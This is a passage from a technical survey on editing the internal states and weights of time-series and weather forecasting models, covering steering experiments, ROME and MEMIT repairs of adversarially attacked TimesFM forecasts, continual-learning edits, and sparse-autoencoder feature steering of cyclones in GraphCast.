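The first two rows show that the later layers can produce the right kind of change. They don't provide a way to repair a forecast, because anyone who already knew the correct change could add it directly to the output. The deployed edit is the realistic one, but it came close for only about a fifth of the pairs. Its median orthogonal error was 0.29, so most of its error was in the size of the change rather than its shape. It relies on simulated training pairs with known answers, and each regression is specific to one model, one layer and one kind of change. These scores cover only the intended change, and the same study measured side effects separately.

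Trend was the easiest property to edit. The deployed edit reached a gain of at least 0.90 in seven of the nine models, including Timer-XL, which had reversed the trend when only the history changed. Trend was probably easier because raising the slope by a fixed amount requires adding the same ramp to every forecast, while the correction needed to change a wave's frequency depends on the wave's height and where it is in its cycle. Deployed gains for frequency ranged from 0.21 in Timer-XL to 0.73 in Chronos-2.

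Yang and colleagues also tried editing along a direction derived from a probe. In a test on 16 combinations of model and parameter, this edit had a gain of 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the deployed edit. The probe direction is good for estimating the parameter, but the later layers hardly respond to it.

### Does a successful edit reveal how the model works?

The projected edits needed a median of only 16 directions to keep 90% of the local edit's gain, although the edited hidden states contain between 1,536 and 196,608 numbers. This seems to suggest that the models store each property in a small, dedicated part of the hidden state.

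A control experiment provides evidence against this. Yang and colleagues shuffled the desired changes, giving each series the change meant for another series from the same law, and solved for the edits again. The median was still 16 directions, and shuffling left the number of directions unchanged in 51 of the 63 combinations. The correct targets gave a more compact result on both of the study's measures in only six combinations. For trend, shuffling should make no difference because every series needs the same ramp, but that can explain at most nine of the 51 ties.

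So the small set of directions mostly reflects how the later layers turn hidden states into forecasts, whatever change the editor requests. The number 16 fits this explanation, since the forecasts have 16 steps and 16 suitable directions could be enough to control them all. Longer forecasts showed some sign of specificity. At 64 steps, the correct targets needed a median of 64 directions, while random targets needed 512. But random targets can have shapes that no series from the law would produce, so this is a weaker test than shuffling.

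The edits also move the hidden state in a different direction than a change in the history does. Replacing the first history of a pair with the second moved the hidden state almost at right angles to the local edit, with a median cosine of 0.028.

That number is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. In the two-number example, a movement of (12, −19) also raises the forecast by 5, since 2 × 12 − 19 = 5, but its cosine with the edit (2, 1) is only 0.10 because most of the movement has no effect on the forecast. Real hidden states can contain far more of this irrelevant movement. In Chronos-2, Yang and colleagues edited 13,824 numbers to control 16 forecast values, so even a correct response could include a lot of it.

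Multiplying the movement by the Jacobian gives better evidence, because it estimates the movement's effect on the forecast. The median gain was only 0.28, so changing the history does mostly fail to move the state in the way needed to change the forecast. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues caution that a successful edit doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

### Outside the fitted range

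An engineer would fit the deployed edit on some series and use it on others. Yang and colleagues tested this on the same 16 combinations without refitting the regression:

| Test series | Deployed gain | Fixed-direction gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in fitting | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Different size of requested change | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Different noise level | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Different parameter range | 0.16 | 0.07 |

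The drop to 0.16 matters most for repairs. Suppose an engineer fits an edit on slowly growing cities and one of them starts growing much faster. The error becomes more serious, but the edit may supply only a small part of the correction, even if the engineer requests the right change.

It is also unclear how much the deployed edit benefits from working inside the network. Under the original conditions, its gain was 0.59, compared with 0.45 for a simpler map directly from the hidden state to the output. When the size of the change differed, the simpler map had a gain of 0.52, and the deployed edit's was about the same. Similarly, in SteerCast, a good correction to the output came close to matching steering.

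### The same question in language models

Researchers had found a related mismatch in language models three years earlier, though it concerned which layer to edit rather than which direction. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly, such as that Paris is in France. They used causal tracing to find the layers that carried each fact. They then used ROME, which changes a single weight matrix, to replace the fact with a false one. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

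Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One weakness is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing still explained at most about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did, so the result doesn't depend only on ROME's high scores.

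Their explanation is that tracing finds where information travels during a run, while an edit at another layer can override that information. The forecasting results look similar. Yang and colleagues tried the local edit on 630 combinations of layer and law across the nine models, and it passed their validation test in 625. When an edit works almost everywhere, its success at one layer is weak evidence of where the model represents the property.

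Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached the same conclusion by asking whether successful edits show where a property is represented. They used probes to select 16 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness in a language model. Simple edits to these heads worked better than simple edits to random heads, but once the edits were optimised, random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 heads individually. Editing any one of five of these worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had scored highly with the probes.

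The main reply to Hase and colleagues is that whether locating a property helps with editing it depends on what the researcher locates. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agreed that tracing a component's effect on the output often helps no more than updating the entire model. But they got better results by editing the MLP layers that look up a fact before later layers turn it into an answer. In one test, they changed which sport the model associated with certain athletes. They then retrained the edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and checked whether it recovered the true sports of the rest. It recovered up to 63% of these when tracing had guided the edit, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. In a second task, where they changed the sport of every athlete in one category, most methods performed about equally well.

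Guo and colleagues used probes to find the lookup layers for the sports facts, choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Probes can therefore help an editor choose a layer, even though editing along a probe's direction may work poorly. They may help less with forecasting models, because probes could often read the slope of a trend from the first layer.

Later studies of language models suggest that the usefulness of localisation for editing varies between models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing effects closely matched edit success across the layers of LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98), but this match did not hold in Dream. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied wrong plus and minus signs in the mathematics of five models. The models mostly settled on the sign in the last quarter of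 their layers, yet the same steering method corrected between 4% and 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. Phi-4 was the hardest to correct, apparently because about 15 layers all wrote the same sign.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes a similar limit in language-model agents. Training only the layers of Qwen that causal tests had picked out meant training 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. This did slightly worse on the main measure but caused less damage elsewhere. The researchers had written down two rules for predicting when such edits would succeed in other model families, and both failed.

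A small trial edit may be a better guide to editing a model than knowing where the model represents a property. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tested ways to predict which steering edits would change a language model's belief without damaging related ones. The model's response to a small trial edit was the strongest predictor, while the apparent storage location of the information was a weak one. The equivalent for a forecasting model would be to try a weak edit on past series with known outcomes, including some whose forecasts should not change.

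## Can one weight change repair a faulty forecast?

*Dynamical Parameters* computed its most accurate edits separately for each series, but a weight edit has to be made only once. In 2026, two master's students at San José State University tried weight edits on TimesFM 2.5 using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method that Hase and colleagues had tested on a language model. Both report that one small change to the weights undid most of the damage from an attack on the model's input.

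### A weight matrix as a memory

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME to change single facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They treat part of an MLP block as a memory. The block's first weight matrix and a nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a vector k, called a key, which is unrelated to the keys in attention. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, and the block adds this value to the residual stream. Changing a fact then means giving one key a new value, in three steps:

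1. Find the key. Meng and colleagues ran the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random texts, and averaged the keys at the name's last token.
2. Find the value. They searched for a vector v* that produces the new answer when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty limits changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the edit moves the tower without turning it into something else.
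3. Write the pair into W.

The third step has an exact solution. Of all the matrices that turn k into v*, ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for a large sample of other keys:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the gap between the desired value and the current one. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys in the sample, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

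The method is very effective on the fact it targets. Across 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after.

### Similar keys share the change

An example with two-number keys and values shows what else the edit does. Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself. The engineer wants the key (1, 0) to produce (1, 1). The gap is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

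The key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1), as it should. But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to produce (0.8, 0.6), now produces (0.8, 1.4), a change that nobody requested. For any other key q, the output moves by this fraction of the requested change:

leak = (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The leak is 0.8 for (0.8, 0.6) and 0 for (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a similar overlap term for language models. It concludes that an edit can leave all other knowledge intact only if the keys are at right angles to one another after rescaling by C.

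The choice of sample matters because C determines which keys the edit protects. The identity matrix corresponds to a sample containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. If the sample also contains (0.8, 0.6) nine times, ROME changes the output for that key by only 0.19 instead of 0.8. But the output for (0, 1), which the edit did not change when C was the identity matrix, now goes from (0, 1) to about (0, −0.02).

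The same could happen in a forecasting model. If an engineer estimates C from electricity loads alone, the formula does not account for river flows or retail sales, and it may shift the side effects to forecasts of those series.

### Attacks on forecasting models

Both student projects repair the effects of adversarial perturbations, which are input changes that an attacker designs to ruin the output. In forecasting, the attacker might tamper with meter readings. According to *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), corrupted readings could bias energy forecasts and lead to bad market decisions by a virtual power plant, which is a group of small energy sources that trades as one plant.

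Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six foundation models on eight datasets. Their main method was projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs access to the model's weights. It repeats one update to the perturbation δ:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇g))

Here g is the forecast error that the attacker wants to increase, and ∇g shows how it responds to each past value. The update moves each attacked value up or down by α, whichever raises the error. Π then trims any change that exceeds the attacker's limit. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 updates with α = 0.05.

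On electricity data, PGD raised the error of TimesFM by 27 times its original size. The TimesFM version attacked was older than the one in the student projects. The same attack raised error by 31% for Moirai, 19% for Time-MoE and 18% for UniTS, another foundation model. Attackers could also aim for a particular false forecast, such as a reversed trend or a slow upward drift. The values just before the forecast began were usually the most sensitive.

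These averages include some large perturbations, the largest of which would be easy to see on a chart. On a series with a variance of 1, the limit on how far each attacked value could move ranged from a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one, and the attacks covered between a quarter of the history and all of it.

A small increase in error under PGD doesn't prove that a model is safe, either. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack called SimBA, which needs only the model's forecasts. SimBA raised Time-MoE's error by 37%, about twice as much as PGD did, probably because the model's design makes its gradients less useful to an attacker. SimBA also raised TimesFM's error by 145%, though PGD raised it much more.

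Laboratory attacks may also give the attacker too much freedom. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing methods design a separate perturbation for each input. But a real meter reading appears in many overlapping inputs, so an attacker who changes it has to use the same false value in all of them.

### Two repairs of TimesFM 2.5

Nagabhushan attacked one channel of the UCI Electricity dataset with PGD, then used activation-patching results to choose which layer to edit, although these had shown only a diffuse peak among the upper-middle MLP blocks. A rank-one update to the model's weights reduced MSE by a factor of 26 and preserved its behaviour on clean inputs. Improvements were similar on other electricity channels.

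Achar (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models*, used the same model and dataset. Achar divided each history of 1,024 steps into four equal segments and attacked only the one to which the forecast was most sensitive. A ROME edit to a single layer then reduced the MSE on four channels by factors of 96 to 860. The same edit also repaired forecasts after two other attacks, FGSM and BIM, at a range of strengths. Achar concludes that the correction is structural and not tuned to one attack.

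The published abstracts of the two projects give these results but leave out the errors before and after editing, the number of attacked histories, and the sample behind C. The factors are hard to compare without the original errors. If one attack raises the MSE to 0.52 and another to 17.2, and an edit brings both down to 0.02, the factors are 26 and 860. The second factor is about 33 times larger only because the attack was stronger.

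### How much of the repair did the method guarantee?

Achar fitted the edit to the clean forecast, the one TimesFM made before the attack. Nagabhushan's "restoration quality" suggests a similar target. Step 3 of ROME guarantees that the chosen key produces the chosen value. So if the search in step 2 finds a value that brings back the clean forecast, the edit is almost guaranteed to work on that attacked history. Such a value is probably easy to find. In *Dynamical Parameters*, edits to the hidden state that used the desired answer produced results close to that answer in every test pair.

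The clean forecast isn't necessarily a good one. If TimesFM was already predicting a flat load for a growing city, a perfect repair would restore that flat forecast. And someone who has the clean history can give it to the model instead of editing the weights, so the repair is useful only if it also works on attacks for which nobody has the clean history.

Achar's results for FGSM and BIM are the best evidence that the edit might remove a general weakness, but both attacks are similar to PGD. FGSM takes one large step in the direction given by the gradient, and BIM takes several small ones, much as PGD does. On the same history, all three are likely to push many of the same values in the same directions and so produce similar keys. By the leak formula, a repair for one should then carry over to the others. The same overlap that spreads an edit to unrelated forecasts would help here, but a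 repair that carries over for this reason doesn't show that the edit removed a general weakness.

An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as SimBA, would be a harder test. In experiments with another type of forecaster, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) found that attacks made without access to the model could cause at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size.

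The most important test missing from the abstracts is a new attack on the edited model. Someone with access to the new weights could run PGD again and might find a different perturbation that works just as well. An old attack may also lose force once the weights change. In the revised version of their study, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks designed for one foundation model transferred weakly to others. A rank-one edit changes a model far less than replacing it does, so weak transfer probably can't explain an 860-fold reduction. A random rank-one change of the same size would be an easy control.

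Zhang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning models on attacked examples made them much more robust, even when the examples came from other domains. Fine-tuning takes more computation than ROME, but it exposes the model to many attacks instead of correcting one. Neither student's abstract compares the two approaches.

### What did the specificity test contain?

Achar reports specificity errors below 0.0015. If this is the mean squared change in forecasts on series with a standard deviation of 1, the typical change is at most about 0.04. For a city whose load has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, that would be a small change of at most about 4 megawatts.

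But the number means little unless we know which series were in the test, and the abstract doesn't identify them. If they were clean versions of the attacked histories, the result shows that the edit does no harm when the attack is absent. If they were loads from other customers, it shows that the edit is safe for similar series. Only series from other domains, such as sales or river flow, could show that the edited TimesFM is still a general-purpose forecaster, but both projects describe experiments on one electricity dataset.

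Specificity tests can also be too easy in language models. Meng and colleagues checked each edit in the set of 10,000 facts against one unrelated fact. An unrelated input's key probably overlaps little with the edited input's key, so the leak should be small. The inputs most at risk are those that resemble the edited one but don't need the correction. For a repaired forecaster, these might be genuine histories that look like attacked ones, such as electricity load that surges in a heatwave. An edit that cancels the effect of a false surge could also cancel the effect of a real one.

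Attacks may be an unusually favourable case for ROME. An attacked history could produce keys that ordinary histories rarely do, and an edit to such keys would leave ordinary forecasts nearly unchanged. This would fit with Nagabhushan's finding that behaviour on clean inputs was preserved. But a city with growing load has a normal history, so its keys probably overlap with those of many other growing series, including the school whose load is about to level off. A large reduction in error after an attack is therefore weak evidence that ROME could safely repair a wrong trend.

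### What happens after several edits?

An engineer may want to fix a second fault later, or to correct a side effect of the first edit. Suppose that, in the two-number example, the engineer notices the leak and uses ROME again to make (0.8, 0.6) produce its original output. C is still the identity matrix. Only the second number of each output changes:

| | Key (1, 0) | Key (0.8, 0.6) | Key (0, 1) |
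|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Before editing | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| After the first ROME edit | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
| After the second ROME edit | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Both requests together, with MEMIT | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The second edit does exactly what the engineer asked for, but it also undoes most of the first edit and nearly halves the output for (0, 1), which had been correct until then.

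The last row uses Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer (MEMIT), a successor to ROME that writes many pairs at once. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes it as a least-squares problem, with one group of terms for the existing associations and another for the new ones. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of M₁ are their desired values, the update for one layer is

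W′ = W + (M₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force the new pairs to be exact. In the example it satisfies neither request fully, but the three outputs taken together are closer to what the engineer wanted. In a real model, MEMIT spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. Editing one layer alters the input to the next, so it recomputes the keys and the remaining gap after each layer, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* explains.

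Most evidence on long sequences of edits comes from language models. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) tracked repeated edits to Llama-3 and GPT-J and found that the edited weights grew larger as editing performance collapsed. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Gupta, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that the norms (overall magnitudes) of the updated matrices also grew in every kind of further training it examined. Gupta, Fang and colleagues consider this growth especially harmful for localised edits, which change only a small part of the model. If one layer's weights keep growing while the others stay the same, its output can come to dominate the residual stream.

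Researchers had found that editing certain single facts with ROME broke the whole model. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced these collapses to irregularities in the original code. An engineer who adapts that code for a forecasting model should therefore rule out such errors before blaming the method.

### Updating a forecaster as new data arrive

Nagabhushan also tested repeated ROME edits and MEMIT on TimesFM, measuring repair quality and specificity, but the abstract gives no results for these tests. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed numbers for a forecasting model in *ORTCL*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI. They used editing to keep a model up to date, not to repair damage from attacks.

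Lin and colleagues started with Timer, a foundation model related to Timer-XL. They cut each dataset into four consecutive periods and updated the model at each one, using 1% of that period's training sequences to build the keys and values. They then tested the model on held-out data from the same period. Alongside ROME and MEMIT they tried AlphaEdit, which allows only changes that should have no effect on a set of protected keys. The table shows how the MSE after each update compares with that of the unedited Timer:

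| Dataset | ROME, period 1 | ROME, period 4 | MEMIT, period 1 | MEMIT, period 4 | AlphaEdit, period 1 | AlphaEdit, period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −31% | −21% | −32% | −25% | −36% | −23% |
| Weather | −5% | +2% | −8% | −2% | −15% | −1% |
| Traffic | −8% | +5% | −14% | +3% | −17% | −3% |
| ETT, average | −22% | −17% | −24% | −24% | −29% | −25% |

Editing clearly helped at first. By the fourth period, forecasts on Weather and Traffic were slightly worse with ROME than with no editing, and most of the other gains had shrunk.

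Accumulated damage is one possible reason, but the periods also differ in how much the forecasts can be improved. The fine-tuning methods in the same study mostly lost some of their advantage too. On Traffic, for example, one of them went from a 12% improvement in the first period to none in the fourth. To separate the two explanations, researchers could edit a fresh copy of Timer for the fourth period only and compare it with the copy edited for all four. The main results do not include this comparison.

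Lin and colleagues argue that repeated edits gradually move the model away from its original feature space, the arrangement of hidden states that the later layers learned to use. They passed data from the first period through the model before and after the later updates, then used t-SNE to plot the hidden states in two dimensions. After AlphaEdit, the two sets of points had visibly separated on both the electricity and the traffic data, even though the method is designed to protect old keys. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because t-SNE can distort the distances between groups of points and a shift in hidden states doesn't always change the forecast. The plots also don't cover ROME or MEMIT.

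Their own method, ORTCL, multiplies the weight matrix by a rotation on each side instead of adding to it:

W′ = RWSᵀ

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so repeated updates can't make the matrix grow. ORTCL also leaves the deeper layers frozen. It had the lowest MSE in all 16 combinations of dataset and period. In the same kind of plot, its old and new hidden states largely overlapped.

In a separate test, Lin and colleagues updated one model on ETTh1, electricity, weather and traffic data in turn, then retested it on the first three. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, the error on these datasets was 3.5%, 16.3% and 8.3% higher than when the model was tuned for each. With ORTCL, the increases were 1.1%, 4.3% and 1.1%. ORTCL therefore reduced the loss of accuracy on earlier datasets but did not prevent it.

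HypoLoop, Li and colleagues' method for editing weights as new observations arrive, applies each new edit to the original weights rather than on top of earlier edits. A candidate edit replaces the previous one only if it lowers the error in cross-validation and doesn't raise the error on past observations by more than a set amount.

These checks did not make the edits reliably beneficial. In Li and colleagues' tests on building load, the best edit reduced the error by about 16% compared with the unedited model, but ordinary training of a few weights achieved about 15%. On wind power, the results ranged from a 1.6% reduction in error to a 17.8% increase, depending on how the system chose the edit. These edits had to improve forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known, whereas Achar fitted the 860-fold repair to a forecast that was already available.

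## Can internal edits correct weather forecasts?

Amplifying a single internal feature has cut a weather model's error on a hurricane's central pressure by as much as 75%. But researchers chose the strength of the amplification for each storm by comparing the edited forecasts with what happened. When they chose the strength using other storms instead, one feature increased the median error. Another feature still cut it by more than half, though a simple correction to the model's output did slightly better.

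### How GraphCast differs from a time-series transformer

These experiments use GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. Chronos and TimesFM read a long history of one or a few series, while GraphCast reads two snapshots of the whole atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a snapshot as 227 values, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for each of about a million points on a global grid. For a ten-day forecast, the model runs 40 times and takes its own latest predictions as input. An edit repeated at every step therefore acts on a forecast that earlier edits have already changed.

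Inside the model, an encoder transfers the grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe, each with a vector of 512 numbers. Sixteen processor layers update these vectors, and a decoder turns them back into weather. There are no attention heads. Each node receives messages along fixed edges, and each layer adds to the node's vector:

v(ℓ+1) = v(ℓ) + MLP(v(ℓ), sum of incoming messages)

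This works much like a residual stream, except that each vector belongs to a place instead of a stretch of time. An editor can change the vectors around the Gulf of Mexico without changing those over Europe. The change may still reach Europe later, because some edges span thousands of kilometres.

Most of the edits act on layer 8, halfway through the model. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) uses linear maps to let the decoder read the mesh after each layer. Every layer improved the forecast in GraphCast and two other weather models, and large-scale patterns formed before small-scale ones.

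### Finding cyclones among the features

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GraphCast's layer 8. They ran the model on 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Their main SAE describes each node with 32 of 4,096 features. Some features tracked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) or daily heating. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no ice data.

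MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the sea-ice match is only a correlation. They also trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights, and its features had daily and seasonal cycles too. Such cycles can come directly from the weather data, so they aren't evidence of anything the model learned.

MacMillan and Ouellette used a stricter check for cyclones, comparing the features with maps on which people had marked the storms. They measured the match with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if a feature misses storms or is active where there are none. Feature 3243 scored 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. For atmospheric rivers, a single neuron already reached 0.30. No feature scored above 0.1 for blocking events, in which a weather pattern stalls for days.

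In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how well sparse autoencoder (SAE) features matched 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, using recorded storm positions and ERA5 pressure. The best feature in their main SAE had a median F1 of 0.512, and the next best had 0.203. They trained four more SAEs on the same layer, changing only the random seed. Each had a different best feature, with scores as low as 0.345. An engineer who retrains the SAE would therefore have to find the cyclone feature again.

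From about layer 8 of GraphCast onwards, the best features matched a cyclone's position six hours ahead better than its current position. This suggests that they are involved in the forecast, but Liu and colleagues stress that a match doesn't show that GraphCast uses a feature. The main feature was also weak while Hurricane Dorian was still developing. Multiplying a weak activation adds little, so scaling up the feature may have the least effect when an early warning would be most useful.

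### Making a storm stronger or weaker

MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied feature 3243 by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the activations so that the SAE's imperfect reconstruction didn't affect the result. Larger factors produced stronger storms, and at 1.5 the storm became stronger than is physically plausible. Feedback probably explains this, since a stronger storm activates the feature more and the next step multiplies that larger activation.

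Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same SAE to try to correct a known fault in GraphCast, which underestimates how far the central pressure falls when a cyclone intensifies rapidly. They looked for features associated with convection (rising moist air) and low-level vorticity (spinning air near the surface), which both strengthen cyclones, and left feature 3243 unchanged.

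To label a feature, the researchers averaged several weather variables over the places where it was active and picked the one that stood out most. They then shifted the feature's map around the globe 127 times, which keeps its shape and latitude but breaks any link with the weather. They kept a label only if its variable stood out clearly more on the original map than on the shifted ones. On data with no real link, this procedure labelled 2.7% of features. The labels are still statistical, so a "convection feature" is active where air is rising unusually fast but may not represent convection.

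For a feature with activation f, the edit is

f′ = f + (α − 1) · max(f − f_normal, 0)

where f_normal is the usual activation at that place and time of year without a storm. Suppose the activation is 5 and its normal level is 2. Setting α to 0 returns it to 2, α = 1 leaves it at 5, and α = 2 raises it to 8. Gu and Last applied this within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position, at all 16 steps of a 96-hour forecast.

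Gu and Last tested seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. Setting α = 0 for the convection feature (number 2401) reduced the forecast fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa), and doing the same for the vorticity feature (number 3316) reduced it by 3.0 hPa. For three control features that were active about as often worldwide, the reduction was less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, the controls were only about 2% as active as the group of convection features, so there was almost nothing to remove, which weakens the comparison. For the convection group, Gu and Last also tested random directions with the same size of change, a fairer control, but they do not report pressure results for these.

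### The best strength is known only afterwards

Amplifying the features reduced the error in most storms. Gu and Last measured the root-mean-square error of each storm's minimum sea-level pressure against ERA5 while the storm intensified. At each storm's best α, amplifying the convection feature cut this error by 2% to 75% (median 51%), and amplifying the vorticity feature cut it by 15% to 71% (median 42%).

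Nobody can pick the best α this way for a storm that is still on its way. For a more realistic test, Gu and Last chose α for each storm from the other six. They also tried a plain output correction, which adds the average pressure error of the other six storms to the unedited forecast. All errors in the table are in hPa:

| Storm | No edit | Convection, best α | Convection, α from other storms | Vorticity, best α | Vorticity, α from other storms | Output correction |
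|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
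| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

The best strength (α) for editing the convection feature varied widely between storms. It was 1.25 for Haiyan and 3 for Michael, and a setting of 3 raised Haiyan's forecast error more than fivefold. When α was chosen using the other storms, five forecasts still improved, but the error more than doubled for Haishen and quadrupled for Haiyan.

The vorticity feature did much better on this test. An α of 3 was the best setting for six storms and close to the best for Haiyan, so choosing α for each storm in hindsight added almost nothing. A fixed α of 3 still isn't a forecasting rule, because Gu and Last picked storms already known to have intensified rapidly. In such storms GraphCast's error mostly has the same sign, so a push towards lower pressure will usually help. A forecaster would have to decide whether to apply the push before knowing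 how the storm would develop. The output correction has the same advantage, because it was also fitted only to storms of this kind.

Wilma, Haiyan and Patricia also fall within 1979–2017, the years of GraphCast's original training data, so Gu and Last tested the edit on later weather for only four of the storms. They also tried five more storms in the Southern Hemisphere, amplifying a group of three convection features with α = 2 for each. The error fell by 70%, 38%, 30% and 5% for four of them and rose by 9% for the fifth.

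All these errors are measured against ERA5, which is too coarse to capture the centre of an intense cyclone. For the seven storms, ERA5's minimum pressure is more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. An edited forecast within 3 hPa of ERA5 could still badly underestimate the real storm's intensity.

### Features tied to the mesh

Some GraphCast features follow the model's mesh instead of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette called them spurious but left open whether they make forecasts worse. An engineer might reasonably want to delete them.

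Gu and Last identified features tied to the mesh by rotating the weather input around the globe by five angles. A feature that responds to a storm should move with it, while one tied to the mesh stays at the same nodes. Six features did not move at any angle. Removing one of them raised the two-day forecast error in 500 hPa height, a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, by 1.50 metres, or 19%, averaged over six start dates in 2020. Removing a feature with similar coverage that was tied to land added almost no error. Many of the other mesh features mattered less, and the effects varied between weather variables.

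The mesh's structure may explain why such a feature could be useful. Lam and colleagues built the mesh from a 12-node solid in six rounds, splitting every triangle into four each round and keeping the edges from all seven meshes, including the original. Each of the original 12 nodes has 35 edges, five from each mesh, while three quarters of all nodes have only six. The well-connected nodes act as hubs for long-range messages, and the later layers may have to process them differently.

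Gu and Last suggest that mesh features might help carry local signals to the rest of the globe, but in a first test, removing one hardly changed the effect of amplifying the vorticity feature. As with attention heads, some of the damage from removing a mesh feature could also come from setting it to zero instead of to its average, though removing it would do harm in either case.

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in the air-pollution version of Aurora, Microsoft's weather model. The feature is active almost entirely along a single line of latitude. The researchers did not measure whether forecasts get worse without it.

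### Beyond the storm's central pressure

Gu and Last argue that an internal edit has an advantage over an output correction because the whole forecast storm develops consistently with the change. This would matter for wind and rain, which a correction to the pressure does not change. But they scored the amplified forecasts only on minimum pressure, and give no error figures for the storm's track, wind or rainfall.

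MacMillan and Ouellette found that their edited versions of Ida kept roughly the same track and died out over land, except at the largest setting. Wind and pressure around the eye also stayed in balance at moderate settings. These checks show that the edited storm was physically plausible, but not that its forecast was more accurate. Gu and Last kept the edited area fixed where the storm began, so a cyclone moving steadily at 20 km/h would leave it after 75 hours, before the forecast ended.

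A single feature can affect several variables at once. When Hu and colleagues removed one feature from Aurora, the model's forecasts of ozone, nitrogen dioxide and the other pollutants changed together. Forecast surface ozone changed by 0.84 parts per billion on average worldwide, but by as much as 24 at individual points.

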